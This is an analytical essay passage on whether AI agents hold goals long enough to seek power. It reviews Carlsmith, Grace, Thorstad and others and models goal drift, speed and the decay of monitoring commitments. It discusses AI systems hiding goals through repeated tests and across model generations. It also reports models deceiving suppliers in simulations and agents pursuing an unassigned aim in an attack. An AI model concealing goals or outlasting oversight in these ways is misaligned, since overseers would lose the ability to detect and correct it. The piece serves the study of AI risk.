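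In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives more specific conditions for an agent to be dangerous. One is that it must stick to its chosen plan, unlike people who resolve to go to the gym every day and then let other priorities take over. Another is that it must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes has no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. The faster an agent could gain power, the less far ahead it would need to look. Carlsmith generally has in mind agents that look more than a month ahead.

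He thinks existing agents already carry out their plans well enough to meet the first condition, at least weakly, but finds their time horizons harder to judge. Companies have little reason to build a system that tries to make as much money as possible for all time, though they may well want one that helps a firm grow over the next five years. A long horizon could still arise by accident, for example if a system trained to avoid harm came to act to prevent harm in the distant future too.

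A system could meet the condition about horizons and still have no lasting goal, like someone who plants an oak and forgets it the next day. A system that forgot its goals after a day could carry out only plans that take a day or less.

Even an agent that meets both conditions may decide not to try, a point Carlsmith thinks some of his earlier work was too vague about. He compares the agent to an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she could take, her chance of success, her scruples, what would happen if she failed, and how content she is with her job. These considerations matter less to a system that could take over easily and in many ways, because it could ignore the consequences of failure and choose a method its scruples allowed.

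### Agents that fall short of maximising

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) thinks that agents are under some pressure to become coherent because incoherence wastes resources, but doubts that this pressure is enough to make them dangerous. She uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without maximising anything. A true maximiser would have a reason to control every resource that might help, whereas a pseudo-agent can pass up effective opportunities. People are pseudo-agents at best. Weak pseudo-agents are even less like maximisers, and need not look for new ways to achieve their goals. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would do its job without any tendency to invent a better plan or to make itself more coherent.

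A more sophisticated system could run Walmart, forecasting demand and making strategic plans, but never try to manipulate people's brains with nanotechnology, because it was not designed to. Grace thinks buyers might prefer such systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

An agent that tries to become more coherent may also fail. Grace describes one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it values oranges, and lowers their value to that of pears. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers pears to apples, apples to bananas, and now bananas to oranges, which it values the same as pears. She concludes that how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and how much goal-directedness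 would lead to disaster, are empirical questions.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) do not rely on utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably. Such a system can be quite safe if its objective is to drive a car across town. But if humanity has so far failed to achieve the objective, a system that achieves it reliably must find new ways to do so. They expect most of those ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition would also make objectives harder to achieve. For example, an AI system that placed political advertisements might be enough to win an election until the other party had one.

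This is a good reply to the idea that weak pseudo-agents could do everything people will want from AI. It does not settle how long a system would keep its goal, because a hard problem need not take long. A system might take an afternoon to find a new way to stop a disease and have no goal afterwards. Soares's argument about obstacles implies that it would have to keep returning to its target, but only until it finished. Jenner and Treutlein deliberately left coherence out of their case, but they noted that it could become important in arguing that systems trained to accept correction might stop accepting it.

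### Coherent agents with scruples

A perfectly coherent agent might not want to take over the world. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, setting aside whether AI systems optimise goals at all. He disputes the inference that because power would help with many goals, many agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he argues, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

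Thorstad tried a familiar example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best when he used it. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood what a person would want, but a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a long task. In the vending-machine simulations, newer models deceived their suppliers when their instructions made the final balance the only measure of success.

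Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which researchers have used to argue that most agents would resist being switched off. A simplified version counts the states an agent could reach. If switching off leads to one state and staying on leads to three, an agent that ranked all four at random would rank being off first only a quarter of the time. Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Dreamland had twelve states, the random agent's favourite would be there 80% of the time. But a sensible agent would regard counting sheep in twelve ways as hardly different from being switched off, so the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off. Training does not set an agent's values at random, so an agent need not favour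 a kind of outcome because it has many versions, just as a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady however many ways there are to do it.

Goal drift makes this objection less reassuring, because scruples can drift too. An agent becomes safer if it loses only its ambition, but more dangerous if it loses only its scruples. Thorstad's bank customer is trustworthy because he will still respect the law next year. Similarly, a test of an AI system's values in January is of little use in December unless those values persist.

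### Accidents and disorderly competitors

Hägele and colleagues offered their bias-variance findings as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The difference affects how people could respond. Carlsmith points out that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination may spread, but it does not try to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. A power-seeking system would look for gaps in people's efforts to contain it. He therefore thinks accidents are much less likely to end in existential catastrophe.

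If AI failures are mostly accidents, the estimated risk of a takeover should fall, but the total harm may not. Suppose AI agents carry out a billion tasks a day, and one in a million ends in a serious accident. That would mean a thousand serious accidents every day, even if no agent kept a goal for more than a few hours. Engineers know many ways to reduce accidents, such as independent checks and limits on what any one machine can do, though these work less well when machines share the same faults. Some incidents are hard to classify as either accidents or the long-term pursuit of a goal. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them, but they did so for days rather than years.

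A common reply to the accident picture is that agents as disorderly as humans could still displace humans. People changed the planet and drove many other species to extinction while quarrelling, forgetting their plans and undermining themselves. They did this without planning over centuries, through many small steps such as clearing another field or making a slightly better tool. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a related worry the "second species argument", which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mostly because humans are more intelligent, so they should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

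Grace thinks human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. AI systems could learn much of what people know by reading, and she guesses they would coordinate better than people do. But they might have no wages, legal rights or positions of authority unless people granted them.

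The history of our species shows that displacing other species doesn't require superhuman coherence. Human-level coherence still might not be enough for AI systems, because they would face opponents who can switch them off and write laws about them. Disorderly agents with many different goals would also get in one another's way.

### Losing influence without an opponent

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. The woodland trust, for example, might have an AI system write its grant applications, then choose its planting sites, and later shortlist its trustees. At each stage the system would do the job better than the staff had, and rival charities would be handing the same work to AI. After twenty years, perhaps nobody at the trust could tell whether the system's advice was good for the wood. This could happen even if the trust replaced the system every year,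 because no version would need to hold a goal for longer than its own job.

In this story, convenience and competition keep the change going, much as they did when farming replaced hunting without anyone choosing it. Jenner and Treutlein mention a similar danger, that people might not notice outcomes getting worse and slowly drift into a world with almost nothing of value. Evidence that AI agents lose their goals is not very reassuring here. Evidence about whether human institutions can keep their purposes is more relevant, because preventing the drift would require someone at the trust to remember why knowing how to judge a wood was worthwhile.

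### Three months and thirty years

The constant-hazard model shows how differently the same rate of drift affects short and long plans. This table uses an invented 5% monthly chance of losing a goal, because nobody has measured the rate for AI agents over such periods.

| Time | Chance of still holding the goal |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% |
| 1 year | 54% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 30 years | about 1 in 100 million |

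If a three-month bid for power had a 20% chance of success with a perfectly persistent agent, it would still have about a 17% chance with this agent. A thirty-year plan would have almost no chance unless something outside the agent kept restoring the goal.

Drift also gives an agent more chances to acquire a dangerous goal. Suppose the agent adopts a new goal whenever it loses one, and one new goal in a hundred leads it to seek power. Over thirty years it would change goals about 18 times and have roughly a 16% chance of becoming power-seeking at least once. A thousand such agents would have about 180 power-seeking episodes, most of them long enough for a three-month plan. Anyone who expects AI systems to be unstable should therefore worry less about a single system with a thirty-year plan and more about a long series of short attempts to gain power.

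The average rate can be misleading when predicting over long periods. If one system in a hundred had only a 0.1% chance of losing its goals each month, about 70% of those systems, or 0.7% of all systems, would keep their goals for thirty years. If every system had the 5% monthly rate, only 0.000001% would. The argument that lock-in is feasible depends on someone deliberately building an unusually stable system, with error correction and resets, so evidence about typical agents does not refute it.

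### Months on the calendar and months of work

An AI system that works a hundred times as fast as a person could do thirty years of work in 3.6 months. Whether it would keep its goal throughout depends on what causes goals to drift. Some causes, such as new instructions, a replacement model or changes in the world, become more likely as time passes. Others depend on how much work the system does, because at each step it can make a mistake that carries over into later steps.

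Let *c* be the hazard per calendar month and *w* the hazard per month of work, where a month of work is what a person would do in a month. A system that works *v* times as fast as a person then has a chance of

S = exp(−(c/v + w)M)

of keeping its goal through *M* months of work. Greater speed reduces the calendar part of the hazard, but not the part that comes from the work. For a system that works at human speed, the invented 5% monthly loss corresponds to a total hazard, *c* + *w*, of about 0.051. For one that works a hundred times as fast, the result depends on how this total divides between the two sources.

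| Source of drift | Chance of keeping the goal through 30 years of work in 3.6 months |
|---|---|
| Calendar time only | 83% |
| Half from each | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Work only | about 1 in 100 million |

If an AI agent's goals drift with calendar time, a fast agent could carry out plans that would take a person a lifetime. If they drift with the amount of work it does, speed only makes it lose its goals sooner. A fast agent needs to hold its goal for only a few days, but that is reassuring about its reliability only if those days don't contain as many opportunities to go wrong as decades of slower work.

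Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to find out whether agents drift because of the number of steps they take or the time that passes. One group of agents would take a million steps in a week and another would take a million steps over a year, with the same model and instructions throughout. If both groups drifted equally, the number of steps would be responsible. The slow group should run in a world that changes during the year, or the experiment would leave out one of the main causes of drift over time. In practice, very fast systems might make the two causes harder to separate, because they could make the world change faster.

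Speed also affects how often people should check on a system. At a hundred times human speed, a system does more than eight years of work between monthly inspections. If all its drift came from the work, a system with the invented 5% rate would have less than a 1% chance of keeping its goal from one inspection to the next. Its owners would need to schedule inspections by the amount of work done, not by the date. A fast bid for power could also be over before the next inspection, though Carlsmith's point about how quickly a system can gain and use power applies here too, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

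### Waiting for an opportunity

Patient concealment requires more of an AI system than a quick bid for power, because the system has to keep its goal for a long time without revealing it. A system with a 1% chance of giving itself away in each test would have a 37% chance of getting through a hundred tests, and less than a 1% chance of getting through five hundred. Erratic behaviour would make such slips more common, although people might dismiss one as a random error.

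Developers often replace models, so a long wait could span several generations. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that different generations, and models from different companies that use similar training methods, will be similar in how well aligned they are. The same hidden goal could then recur even if no model passed it to the next, and evidence that individual agents drift would be a poor guide to how long the goal would last.

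Successive models can have the same goal without sharing a plan. Each new model would have to work out that earlier models had been waiting, or start again. Carlsmith adds that models that want power for themselves may have little reason to help one another, even if they are copies. Concealment across generations therefore seems to require either a way to pass on information or very similar reasoning by each new model.

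### Human promises have hazard rates too

A hidden goal is dangerous only if it lasts until people's safeguards fail, so an estimate of the risk also has to include how long safeguards last. Suppose that a misaligned system has a 5% monthly hazard of losing its hidden goal, and that the people watching it have a 1% monthly hazard of giving up their monitoring. If both rates are constant, the chance that monitoring ends first is

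1% / (1% + 5%) = 17%.

If the hidden goal were as durable as the monitoring, it would have a 50% chance of outlasting the monitoring. The result depends on their relative durability, not on whether either would last for decades. If AI systems are unlikely to hold a goal for thirty years because all bounded agents drift from their goals, the same is true of safety teams and regulators.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a recent example of a safety commitment that changed. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and was a comprehensive rewrite based on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer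 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for this condition is that a pause by one careful company would do little good if less careful rivals carried on, and might leave them with the most advanced systems. The objection is that companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. The news site Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

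Whether Anthropic's change was drift or an endorsed revision depends on why it made the promise in 2023. If it wanted to bind itself under competitive pressure, then that pressure was a poor reason to drop the promise. If it wanted to make AI development safer overall, and had learnt that pausing alone would not do so, the change could have been an endorsed revision. Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders can at least compare the versions.

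The promise lasted 29 months, but a single promise is too little evidence to estimate a hazard rate. Under the constant-hazard model, the 95% confidence interval for the average lifetime runs from 8 months to 95 years. Researchers could narrow this range by recording when AI companies made each safety commitment, whether they kept it, and when they weakened or dropped it.

People also have more control over whether they keep monitoring than over the persistence of a goal they may not know exists. In the example with monitoring, halving the chance that people give up would reduce the risk from 17% to 9%, the same reduction as if hidden goals faded twice as fast. They could do this by leaving the decision to end monitoring to someone who wouldn't profit from it, such as a regulator or a court.
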